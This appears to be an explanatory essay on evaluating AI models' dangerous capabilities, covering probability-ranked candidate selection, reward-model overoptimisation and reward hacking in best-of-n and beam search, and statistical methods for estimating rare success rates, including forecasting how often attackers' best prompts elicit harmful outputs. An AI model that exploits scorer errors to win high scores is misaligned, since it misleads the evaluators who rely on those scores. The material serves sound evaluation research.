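The effect depends on how many good answers a task allows. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammar correction, using the same type of neural network for both. A sentence usually has many good translations but only a few sensible corrections.

They measured this by taking several human answers to the same input and counting the edits needed to turn one into another, relative to their length. Human translations differed from one another much more than human corrections did.

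Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply. Grammar correction improved up to a width of about 10 and then stayed level. From that width on, the search always found the most probable correction, which was usually good. The top correction had an average probability of about 40%. In translation, even a beam width of 500 missed the most probable output for more than 20% of sentences.

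By this reasoning, ranking by probability should be fairly safe for a multiple-choice question or a short factual answer, but much less safe for an exploit or a laboratory protocol, which a model could write in thousands of ways. None of these studies tested such tasks, so this is an extrapolation based on the same arithmetic.

### Do current language models have the same problem?

The translation models were small, and their developers trained them only to reproduce example translations. Developers of current language models also start by training them on large amounts of text, but then train them further on human preferences or on tasks with checkable answers. This later training rewards answers that score well, so it won't necessarily keep the probabilities accurate.

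Measurements on older models suggest that a model's confidence in an answer often doesn't match its chance of being correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions and found an average gap of 0.7 percentage points after pre-training and 7.4 points after further training. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, also found poor calibration after training on human preferences, but a single temperature adjustment largely corrected it.

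Both results concern multiple-choice answers from models several generations old. They don't show how well a 2026 model is calibrated over a long program, and outsiders often can't check this because many developers don't release full token probabilities.

Later training may also improve the most probable answer. It concentrates probability on answers that earned a high reward, and an empty answer to a hard problem earns none. The old failure may therefore be rarer now, though a model could still come to assign very high probability to a wrong approach.

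There is also direct evidence that favoring probable text can help. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled from models that had not yet had reinforcement learning, using a sharpened distribution in which each complete answer's probability is raised to the power α = 4 and then rescaled. To draw from this distribution, their program repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onwards and compares the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep.

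Karan and Du's method differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model starts a phrase with "the" 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely words, and with "a" 40% of the time, followed by "dog" 90% of the time or "cat" 10% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of phrases that start with "the" rises to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of complete phrases instead lowers it to 48%, because "a dog" (36%) is more probable than any phrase that starts with "the" (20% each). The method therefore favors early tokens that have a highly probable continuation.

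One 7-billion-parameter maths model had an accuracy of about 50% on the MATH-500 problems with ordinary sampling, about 69% with a lower temperature, and about 75% with a more elaborate sampling method. Lowering the temperature was therefore enough to get most of the gain. Reinforcement learning on the same model gave about 79%.

These results are compatible with the translation evidence, because sampling from a sharpened distribution is still far from always choosing the most probable text. If the empty answer again has a probability of 1%, and the remaining 99% is spread evenly over about 312 answers at roughly 0.3% each, ordinary sampling gives an empty answer 1% of the time, sampling with α = 4 does so 24% of the time, and a search for the maximum always does. Moderate sharpening removes many careless slips, which matter a lot in a long calculation. Sharpening does harm when a bad answer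 is more probable than any single good one, and a maths model probably has few such bad answers.

Favoring more probable text can also hurt agents. The coding model DeepSWE-preview solved about a third fewer issues at temperature 0, where it nearly always takes the most probable token, than at temperature 1.0. Evaluators therefore need to test whether favoring probable text helps for each model and task.

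### Remedies

Length normalisation divides a text's log-probability by its number of tokens, so the search compares averages instead of totals. In the 20-token example, the correct answer averages −0.29 per token and the empty one −4.6, so the correct answer scores much higher.

In practice, the method only partly helps. Koehn and Knowles found that it improved the best quality for five of their eight language pairs, but quality still fell at larger beam widths. On about half of Stahlberg and Byrne's test set, it raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 that ordinary beam search reached with a width of 10. Yang and colleagues' translations from Chinese were still about 12% too short when they used it. Predicting the right length from the source sentence worked better for them, and quality then rose slightly as the beam widened from about 15 to about 40.

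Scoring answers by average log-probability per token also favours padding. Adding 80 tokens of boilerplate, each with probability 0.99, to the correct answer raises its average from −0.29 to −0.07 without making it more correct. Borgeaud and Emerson found that length normalisation made image captions longer but lowered BLEU from 26.3 to 24.7 at beam width 100.

Recalibration corrects the token probabilities. Kumar and Sarawagi trained a small correction that accounted for the end marker and for how much of the source sentence the model had already covered. Before the correction, widening the beam lowered their six models' scores by 0.4 to 1.2 BLEU points. Afterwards, it lowered five models' scores by 0.1 to 0.4 points, while the sixth model's loss grew slightly, from 0.5 to 0.6.

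These figures may overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers tested it on a data set that had also supplied half of the examples used to train the correction. Overconfidence in the end marker can't be the full explanation, because the model with the largest loss, 1.2 points, had given the end marker too little probability.

A simple temperature adjustment improved calibration for most of the models but slightly lowered translation quality for most of them. Even perfect calibration would not solve the problem of atypical answers.

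Plain sampling needs no correction, because a bad answer with a 1% probability turns up about 1% of the time. But single samples are often mediocre, so someone still has to choose among several. One option is to choose the candidate that most resembles the others, which works like a majority vote for texts that never match exactly. This method rejects an empty answer because it resembles none of the other candidates. With a method of this kind, Borgeaud and Emerson's captions kept improving up to a beam width of 100. Choosing this way still favors whatever the model usually writes, so it would discard a rare success.

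### What this means for an evaluation

Ranking candidates by the model's own probability can hide a capability that ordinary sampling would reveal. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the counterpart of the empty translation is probably a refusal, which is short and nearly always worded the same way.

Suppose a model asked to write an exploit succeeds in 30% of attempts, fails in 65%, and refuses in 5%, always with the same short sentence. Its exploits are hundreds of tokens long and all different, so each is far less probable than the refusal. An evaluator draws 50 candidates and submits the most probable one. At least one of the 50 is a refusal 92% of the time, and the evaluator then submits the refusal. The measured success rate therefore can't be above 8%, although a single random attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the 50 candidates almost always include a working exploit. With 100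 candidates, the measured rate would be below 1%. Drawing more candidates has the same effect here as widening a beam.

Length normalisation would probably rescue this case, but it could then favor long, repetitive programs over short ones that work.

Evaluators who grade complete random attempts avoid this problem. It can return when candidates are selected for review by their probability, for example if a human expert sees only the actions to which the model assigns the highest probability, or if software ranks partial chains of reasoning by perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is per token). A very low temperature carries a related risk, because fifty attempts that all follow the most probable path provide little more information than one.

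An evaluator who ranks candidates by probability can check whether the ranking discards better answers by grading a random sample of the rejected ones. If the rejected candidates succeed more often than the selected ones, the ranking is understating what the model can do, and the evaluator should instead select answers by testing them directly, or grade all of them.

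## When does a noisy scorer undo the gain from more candidates?

Every scorer makes mistakes, whether it uses the model's own probabilities or a reward model trained for the job. Searching through more candidates makes it more likely that one is right, but it also gives more wrong answers a chance to score too high. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) argues that search does more harm than good beyond a certain number of candidates, and derives a formula for that number. The formula helps predict how high the best wrong answer will score, but the kind of random noise it assumes can't by itself make search worse than taking a single sample.

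### How high the best wrong answer scores

In their model, exactly one of n candidates is correct. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the search keeps the candidate with the highest score. The correct candidate's true quality is Δ higher than that of each other candidate. The errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

The correct candidate gets one random error, which averages zero. The n − 1 wrong candidates also get one each, but only the luckiest of them has to beat the correct one. The chance that a normal error exceeds x standard deviations is roughly e^(−x²/2), so the expected number of wrong candidates above that level is about (n − 1)e^(−x²/2). This equals 1 when x = √(2 log(n − 1)), using natural logarithms. The best wrong candidate therefore scores about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) above its true quality. With 100 wrong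 candidates, that is about 3.0σ. (The approximation runs high for small n, and the exact average is 2.5σ.)

Dalal and colleagues expect search to help only while Δ is larger than this bonus. Squaring both sides of Δ > σ√(2 log(n − 1)) and solving for n gives the proposed limit:

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The limit rises steeply as the scorer improves. In this version of beam search, a beam of width k extends each of its k partial answers with k continuations, giving k² candidates at each step.

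| Δ/σ | Proposed limit on n | Widest beam | Top-scoring candidate is correct | Random candidate is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 76% (n = 2) | 50% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | 71% (n = 8) | 12.5% |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | 69% (n = 91) | 1.1% |

### Can equal noise make search harmful?

The last two columns follow from the paper's assumptions, although the paper doesn't calculate them. At the proposed limit, the top-scoring candidate is correct about 70% of the time, far more often than a random one. It is also more likely to be correct than a random one past the limit. With Δ/σ = 2 and 100 candidates, the top-scoring candidate is correct 32% of the time, compared with 1% for a random one.

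If all candidates' random errors come from the same distribution and correct candidates have higher quality than wrong ones, the top-scoring candidate is correct at least as often as one picked at random. Take any case in which a wrong candidate has the highest score, and swap its error with that of a correct candidate. The correct candidate now scores highest, because it has the wrong candidate's error and a higher quality. The two cases are equally likely, so each correct candidate comes first at least as often as each wrong one. This holds for any shape of distribution. It should also hold at each step of a beam search, provided that the errors are fresh each time.

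In the paper's model, the success rate falls with n because exactly one candidate is correct, however many the search considers. In ordinary sampling, more candidates usually include more correct ones. Suppose each candidate has an independent 30% chance of being correct and Δ = σ, so that the proposed limit is 2.6 candidates. The selected answer is correct 30% of the time with one candidate, 41% with two, 65% with ten and 84% with a hundred. A perfect scorer would reach 97% with ten, so the noise in this example reduces the gain from more candidates but doesn't undo it.

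Dalal and colleagues assume that only one candidate is correct, which they call the hardest case for search. They describe their limit as conservative because search may keep helping beyond it. But they also write that they expect search to degrade performance beyond the limit, which doesn't follow if the comparison is with a single sample.

Selecting from more candidates can make accuracy worse than that of a single sample only if the scorer's errors favour wrong answers. Suppose a model is right half the time, and 1% of its wrong answers have some feature that earns them the highest score. The scorer ranks every right answer above the other wrong ones. The selected answer is then correct 50% of the time with one candidate, 95% with ten, 61% with a hundred and less than 1% with a thousand.

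The paper treats the errors as independent because the software samples and scores each candidate separately. This makes one candidate's error independent of another's, but the errors can still depend on whether the answer is correct. For example, a scorer that overrates a confident tone will favour confident wrong answers.

### The beam search experiment

Dalal and colleagues tested their argument on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and beam widths from 1 to 4. Each candidate was a possible next paragraph of reasoning instead of a next token. They compared the model's own perplexity as a scorer with Math-Shepherd, a separate model trained to estimate the probability that a reasoning step is correct.

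| Scorer | Model | Accuracy at width 1 | Accuracy at width 4 | Change (points) | Change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% ± 1.0 | 71.4% ± 1.5 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% ± 1.3 | 54.3% ± 3.4 | −5.4 | −1.5 |
| Perplexity | Mistral-7B | 42.4% ± 1.6 | 38.5% ± 2.7 | −3.9 | −1.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% ± 1.2 | 75.1% ± 1.3 | +3.4 | 1.9 |
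| Math-Shepherd | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2% ± 1.7 | 65.4% ± 2.4 | +6.2 | 2.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | Mistral-7B | 42.3% ± 2.7 | 51.2% ± 3.7 | +8.9 | 1.9 |

The ± figures are standard errors across subjects and three seeds (repetitions with different random draws). The last column treats the two widths as independent measurements, and on that basis neither fall clearly exceeds the noise, since a change usually has to reach about two standard errors to count as evidence. This test may be too strict, because the standard errors include differences in difficulty between subjects, which affect both widths alike. A question-by-question comparison would be more precise and might confirm the falls.

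The difference between the scorers is better supported. At width 4, Math-Shepherd beat perplexity by 11.1 points for Llama and 12.7 for Mistral, more than 2.5 standard errors in both cases.

The experiment doesn't test the formula itself, because the researchers didn't measure Δ or σ. They inferred a limit of width 1 for perplexity because wider beams didn't help. With Math-Shepherd, accuracy was highest at width 4, the widest they tried, so they didn't find a turning point. Wider beams would have required a lot of compute, as one subject and seed already took about a week on a single GPU.

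They also looked at 25 biology questions that Mistral got right at width 1 and wrong at width 4. The wrong answers consistently had better perplexity scores, but a search that keeps the best scores from a larger pool will usually end up with a better score whether or not its answer is right. If the accuracy drops are real, the likely cause is that perplexity systematically favours predictable text, as in machine translation.

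### Over-optimising a reward model

A search can also exploit the mistakes of a trained scorer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. They used the smaller models to pick the best of up to 60,000 answers. As the number of answers grew, the gold score of the selected answer rose at first and then fell.

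A simple formula described the gold score R, measured from the average for a single sample:

R = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from ordinary samples, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because d grows very slowly with the number of candidates, n, a score that peaked at 150 candidates would return to the level of a single sample only at about 26 million. That is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that adding candidates can start to lower the score long before selection becomes worse than no selection.

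Gao and colleagues also concluded that independent, normally distributed noise could not explain the fall. They attributed it mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out which kinds of error can cause a fall when quality has an upper and a lower limit.

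| Errors in the scores | Quality of the selected answer as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, unrelated to quality | Keeps rising |
| Laplace (fatter tails than normal), unrelated to quality | Rises, then levels off |
| Very heavy tails, unrelated to quality | Eventually returns to the average of a single sample |
| Normal, but largest for poor answers | Can end up below the average of a single sample |

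When the distribution of the scorer's errors has very heavy tails, an extreme score almost always comes from an enormous error, so it is weak evidence of the answer's quality. If the errors are largest for poor answers, the highest scores go mainly to poor answers that the scorer overrated by chance.

Such failures were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. For three of those reward models, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct less often than a random one, by 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points. For a fourth, accuracy peaked at two candidates and had fallen 5.9 points by 32. Programming is the closest of the five tasks to writing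 exploits, but one benchmark of short programs is weak evidence about exploit writing.

Larger pools can reveal failures that don't appear with 32 candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used a reward model to choose among a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to school-level maths problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The peak is slightly too high because it is the best of several noisy results, but not by enough to explain falls this large.

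To counter this, they subtracted a penalty from the scores of unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and used its prediction error to measure how unusual an answer was. On the school-level problems, the penalty raised peak accuracy to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. It was less effective on the reasoning tasks, where accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the penalty could also count against a rare success, which may look unusual too.

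Another option is to pick at random but give higher-scoring candidates a better chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with 75 candidates on robot-control models. The method helped only modestly, and no single setting was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding violations.

The amount of data used to train the scorer also limits how many candidates are worth generating. For *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters. The best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the improvement would therefore require raising that number to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. In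 their theory, the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

### Searching with a step scorer

Best-of-n uses the scorer once, on complete answers. A search guided by a step scorer uses the scorer repeatedly, so it has more opportunities to exploit the scorer's mistakes. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared best-of-n with beam search, a search of this kind, on competition maths problems, with up to 256 answers each. Beam search did better on small budgets but often fell behind best-of-n on large ones. On easy problems, its accuracy dropped as the budget grew. Some of its solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others stopped after one or two steps. On moderately hard problems, beam search stayed ahead, probably because ordinary sampling rarely found a right answer.

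Search can even reduce coverage. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided beam search with independent sampling. The scorer was a model trained to predict whether a partial answer would lead to a right one. On the hardest problems in one benchmark, coverage was 7.0 percentage points higher with guided search than with independent sampling when each produced one answer, but 23.9 points lower when each produced 32. On hard problems unlike those in the training data, it was 32.8 points lower at 32 answers.

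The search generated eight candidates for every one it kept, so it used more computation than independent attempts, yet it did worse. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and task, the scorer had at some step discarded every partial answer that could still have led to a correct one. The models were small and from 2025 or earlier, but these results still give an evaluator reason to prefer independent attempts when the question is whether a model can ever solve a hard task.

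Results also vary between scorers. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B did worse with a search guided by Math-Shepherd than with majority voting, while some other step scorers gave large gains. Dalal and colleagues found a 6.2-point gain for the same model and scorer, but they compared search with a single sample, which is usually easier to beat than a majority vote.

A scorer's small errors can build up over a long answer. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give an example in which a model writes the letters a, b and c at random and the goal is a random string without c. If the scorer overrates strings that end in a by 10%, the search writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. After 400 letters, the string contains about 210 a's on average instead of 200, within ordinary variation. After 10,000 letters, it contains about 5,240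 instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many. Every string still meets the goal, so the error reduces variety without reducing accuracy. In a real task, the same drift could keep the search on one unproductive approach.

Their remedy is a search that can step back as well as forward. It moves to a next step with a weight equal to the model's probability for that step times the scorer's value for the result, and it moves back with a weight equal to the scorer's value for its current position. The search therefore enters an overrated partial answer too often but also leaves it too often, and the two errors cancel. If the final check is exact and the scorer is never wrong by more than a fixed factor, the finished answers come as close as desired to the right distribution.

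The running time in this guarantee grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length. The experiments were small and used tasks such as matching brackets and writing short Python tests. The improvements mostly required extra computation. An agent could use the method only if the software can restore the environment to an earlier state.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Even when selection works well, the winner's own score overstates its quality. A candidate can come first because it is good, because its error was favourable, or both. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and the errors average zero, the expected quality of a candidate with score s is

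average quality + (s − average quality) × (variance of quality)/(variance of quality + variance of error)

Suppose quality and scoring error both have a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the amount by which a candidate's score exceeds the mean is then due to error. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates scores about 2.2 above the mean, but its quality is only about 1.1 above. For the highest-scoring of 100, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8. Sampling more candidates improves the selected answer even though its score overstates its quality by more, so an inflated score isn't a sign that the selection went wrong.

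Dalal and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected overstatement from the top score, but didn't test this. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate in a pool wouldn't change which one wins, and subtracting it only from the leader would often make the runner-up win for no good reason. The correction makes more sense when comparing winners from pools of different sizes.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring the winning candidate again and reporting the new result. When the task is to speed up GPU code, for example, timings vary from run to run, so the fastest recorded time is partly luck. Timing the winning program again removes that bias. A reward model usually repeats its errors when it is run again, so in that case the new measurement has to come from a grader with different errors.

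### Choosing n with a pilot run

A scorer is useful when grading is expensive, for example when an expert has to review each laboratory protocol. Evaluators can use a pilot run to decide how many candidates to generate before the scorer picks one for review.

The evaluator draws a pool of candidates for each pilot task, then scores and grades them all. This pool is enough to calculate the success rate for every n up to its size. Suppose the pool has K candidates, ranked from the lowest score to the highest. The candidate at rank j has the highest score among n random picks with probability C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding these probabilities for the correct candidates gives the success rate of best-of-n.

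Suppose a scorer ranks five answers from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), and only those ranked 3 and 4 are correct. If we draw some of the five at random, without replacement, and submit the highest-ranked one, the success rate is 40% with one draw, 50% with two, 40% with three, 20% with four and 0% with all five. Averaging these rates over many tasks, separately for each number of draws, shows where the success rate peaks.

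Dalal and colleagues recommend a smaller test that compares beam width 2 with width 1 on a small set of questions. This can reveal a scorer that does harm from the start, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other patterns: as candidates are added, true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Comparing only the first two points can't distinguish all of these.

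They also suggest looking at the gap between the top two scores, which requires no grading. With perplexity as the scorer, 44% of the gaps in their biology runs were below 0.1. A small gap is a weak warning sign, though, because the top two candidates may both be correct, and the gap tends to shrink as the pool grows.

The n that looks best in the pilot may have come first partly by luck, so its success rate there may be too high. Choosing n on half of the tasks and measuring the success rate on the other half avoids this problem. Gui and colleagues did this with their reward models. On the six combinations in which high scores were misleading, capping n raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates. Over all 65 combinations, the average gain was less than 1 point.

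A pilot needs a fair number of tasks, because with 100 tasks and one selected answer for each, the standard error of a success rate can be as high as 5 percentage points, too large to detect a 4-point fall. The pilot's results also don't justify using an n larger than the number of candidates in its pools, because a rare wrong answer with an extreme score may not have appeared yet.

The pilot should also use tasks that the model sometimes solves. If the model succeeds in only 0.1% of attempts, about 94% of pools of 64 candidates will contain no correct answer, and evaluators will learn almost nothing about whether the scorer can recognise a correct answer.

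## How can a very low success rate be estimated?

A model that succeeds in 0.1% of its attempts will fail a hundred times in a row about 90% of the time, so an evaluator often sees only failures. Ten failures still allow a single-attempt success rate p of up to 26% (the 95% upper limit), because at that rate ten independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time (0.74^10). An attacker with fifty attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed.

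If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, which would cost about $500,000 at the $168 per run reported for AISI's harder network. Even then, an attacker with fifty attempts could have a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within about 30% would take about 11 successes, or about 11,000 attempts.

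To estimate a very low success rate without running a very large number of attempts, evaluators can either break the rare success into more common events or extrapolate from a small number of attempts to a large one. Both methods require assumptions that the attempts don't test.

### Multiplying the success rates of stages

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind proposed two methods of breaking up the event in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Their milestone method divides a task into stages and assumes that the model must complete all of them in a fixed order. The evaluators start the model at the beginning of each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it reaches the next milestone. The estimate for the whole task is the product of these rates:

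p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose a task has three stages of equal length and the model passes each one 10% of the time, so p = 0.1%. A hundred complete attempts would have only about a 10% chance of including any success. A hundred attempts at each stage take roughly the same amount of work but produce about ten successes per stage. This reduces the standard error of the estimate of p from 0.32 to 0.05 percentage points.

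Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) proved in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the milestone estimate is never noisier than an estimate from the same number of complete attempts, if every stage is necessary.

Evaluators also need a starting point for each later stage. Phuong and colleagues used a human-written solution to the earlier stages. This can make the next stage easier than it would be after the model's own messy work, or harder if the model has trouble following someone else's approach. Evaluators can instead continue from a randomly chosen attempt in which the model passed the previous stage.

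### Charging for an expert's help

If the model never passes one of the stages, the product is zero. In that case, Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N. A person helped the model, and the evaluators estimated p from how much help it needed.

At each step, the model writes N candidate actions, and the software ranks them by the probability the model assigns to the text, which is an unreliable guide to quality. An expert reads down the list and takes the first candidate that they think will make progress. If that candidate is at position i, the method counts this as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so each bit halves the estimated probability of success. A choice at position i therefore multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

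If the expert picks candidates 1, 3 and 2 in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, or about 0.7%, which is equivalent to a total of about 7.2 bits. If the expert picks the first candidate at each of ten steps, the estimate is 1/1024, even if every other candidate would have worked just as well.

The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so they can serve as the probabilities of choosing each position. These probabilities are set by convention rather than measured from the model.

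### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that models could solve often enough for the success rate to be measured directly. The tasks involved running programs and solving logic and maths problems, and they chose ones in which each stage depended on the one before. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted the other four.

The researchers ran 100 complete attempts per task and 100 attempts per stage, starting the later stages from the model's own successful work. For expert best-of-N, they ran three guided attempts per task with 16 candidates at each step. The table compares the estimates with the share of complete attempts that produced a correct final answer.

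| Task | Measured success rate | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 95% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 5.5% |
| Freon volume | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 31.7% | 39.8% | 1.7% |
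| Debugging | 40% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 5.0% |
| Fibonacci square | 29% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| Marathon pace | 25% | 17.6% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| Agent script | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

On seven of the ten tasks, the measured rate was above the upper limit of the milestone estimate. On two of these, Collatz sequence and marathon pace, the gap was smaller than the measured rate's standard error of about 4 percentage points. Most of the other gaps were too large to be noise.

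The milestone method did much better when the researchers counted a complete attempt as a success only if the model had also submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. Only one task then fell outside its interval. So the multiplication mostly worked, and the problem was that models often reached the right final answer while skipping or reordering milestones.

More attempts can't correct this bias. If a model succeeds by the planned route 0.1% of the time and by some other route 0.5% of the time, the milestone estimate will settle at 0.1%. The bias is probably larger for realistic tasks, because an intruder usually has many ways into a network.

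The agent script task is the only one in the test with a very low success rate, and its estimate depended heavily on the starting point. Only 7 of 100 attempts passed the first stage, all with poor solutions, and continuing from those gave an estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The measured rate under the strict rule was 1%, so the first estimate was ten times too low and the second was about four times too high. The nine other tasks had success rates of at least 25%, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the methods are at rates of one in a thousand or below.

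Milestones are still used to record gradual improvement that a pass-or-fail result would hide, as Shah and colleagues recommend. This use is less demanding because it doesn't require multiplying the stage rates or assuming that there is only one route.

### Why the expert estimates were too low

Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on every task. On repeated doubling, the model only has to submit 1, double it, submit the result, and so on through eight milestones. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, the value that eight first choices would give (1/2⁸).

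Højmark and colleagues explain the error by comparing the method with importance sampling, which changes a procedure so that rare successes become common, then weights each success to cancel the change. The weight is the outcome's probability under the ordinary procedure divided by its probability under the changed one. Suppose a step normally succeeds 1% of the time and help raises this to 50%. Each success should then count as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. A hundred attempts with help produce about 50 successes, for a weighted total of about 1, which gives the correct rate of 1 in 100.

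If an expert can always find a useful candidate, the right weight for a step is the share of candidates that would have made progress, because that is how often the model would have chosen well by itself. Expert best-of-N uses the position of the chosen candidate instead. Suppose that useful candidates are spread randomly through a long list. The average weight is then easy to calculate:

| Share of candidates that are useful | Right weight | Average weight in expert best-of-N |
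|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The weights are nearly right for hard steps but much too low for easy ones, and the errors multiply across steps. If a task has ten steps and 80% of the candidates at each step are useful, the model succeeds about 11% of the time, but the average estimate is about 0.02%. The smaller error on hard steps fits the test results, where the estimate for the hardest task was only about four times too low.

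The estimate can still be too high, so it isn't a safe lower limit. If only one candidate in 16 is useful and it ranks first, the weight is 1/2, about eight times too high. With only three guided attempts, a few lucky rankings could raise the estimate a lot.

No formula for converting bits into a probability can fix the method. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world". Each step adds at least one bit but barely changes the success rate. With enough of them, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one, so any formula would assign both the same probability even though their success rates differ.

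A better approach is to have the expert count the useful candidates at each step and use their share of all candidates as the weight. On the same ten tasks, this gave estimated success rates of 98% for repeated doubling but only 24% for freon volume, where the measured rate was 91%. One likely reason for the remaining error is that the method treats any candidate that isn't useful as fatal, when a model can often recover from a bad step. The expert also has to judge every candidate instead of stopping at the first good one.

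### Rare-event methods from engineering

Like subset simulation, the milestone method expresses a rare event as a series of more common ones. *SCARCE* (2026) describes subset simulation as a long-established method in structural reliability, where engineers estimate the chance of failures too rare to observe.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a related method called adaptive multilevel splitting. The method draws a population of samples and scores each by how close it comes to the rare event. It sets a threshold from those scores and replaces the samples below it with copies of the rest. It then randomly alters the copies so that they are no longer identical, while keeping them above the threshold. It repeats this with higher thresholds until the samples reach the event, then estimates the event's probability by multiplying together the shares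 of samples that passed each threshold.

For example, if 10% of the samples at each of four levels pass that level's threshold, the estimate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 samples per level, the method takes about 4,000 samples, plus the work of altering the copies. If we drew 4,000 ordinary samples instead, they would probably include no successes.

The thresholds apply to a score, so nobody has to specify the order of the stages in advance. But the score has to rise as a sample gets closer to success, and such a score is hard to design for a cyberattack that may seem likely to fail until the last step. The software must also be able to save and copy the state of an agent's environment.

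Importance sampling is similarly difficult because someone has to design a changed procedure that makes the event common. According to *SCARCE*, an earlier method for estimating the probability of rare single-token outputs needed a newly tuned procedure for each behaviour. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still at a very early stage. Højmark and colleagues recommended methods of this kind for agents but did not test them.

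### Forecasting from the most effective prompts

Another approach is to measure how the results change over a small number of attempts and extend the trend. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for an attacker who tries many different prompts. Each prompt has its own probability of producing the harmful output, and most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities.

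The researchers estimate this probability, p, for each prompt in a small evaluation set, then use the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions, −log p for the prompt with the highest p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

For example, suppose that −log p, in natural logarithms, is 12 for the best of 100 prompts and 9 for the best of 1,000. It shrank by a quarter when the number of prompts grew tenfold, so the forecast is 6.75 for 10,000 prompts and about 5.06 for 100,000. This means the best of 1,000 prompts works 0.012% of the time, and the best of 100,000 should work about 0.6% of the time.

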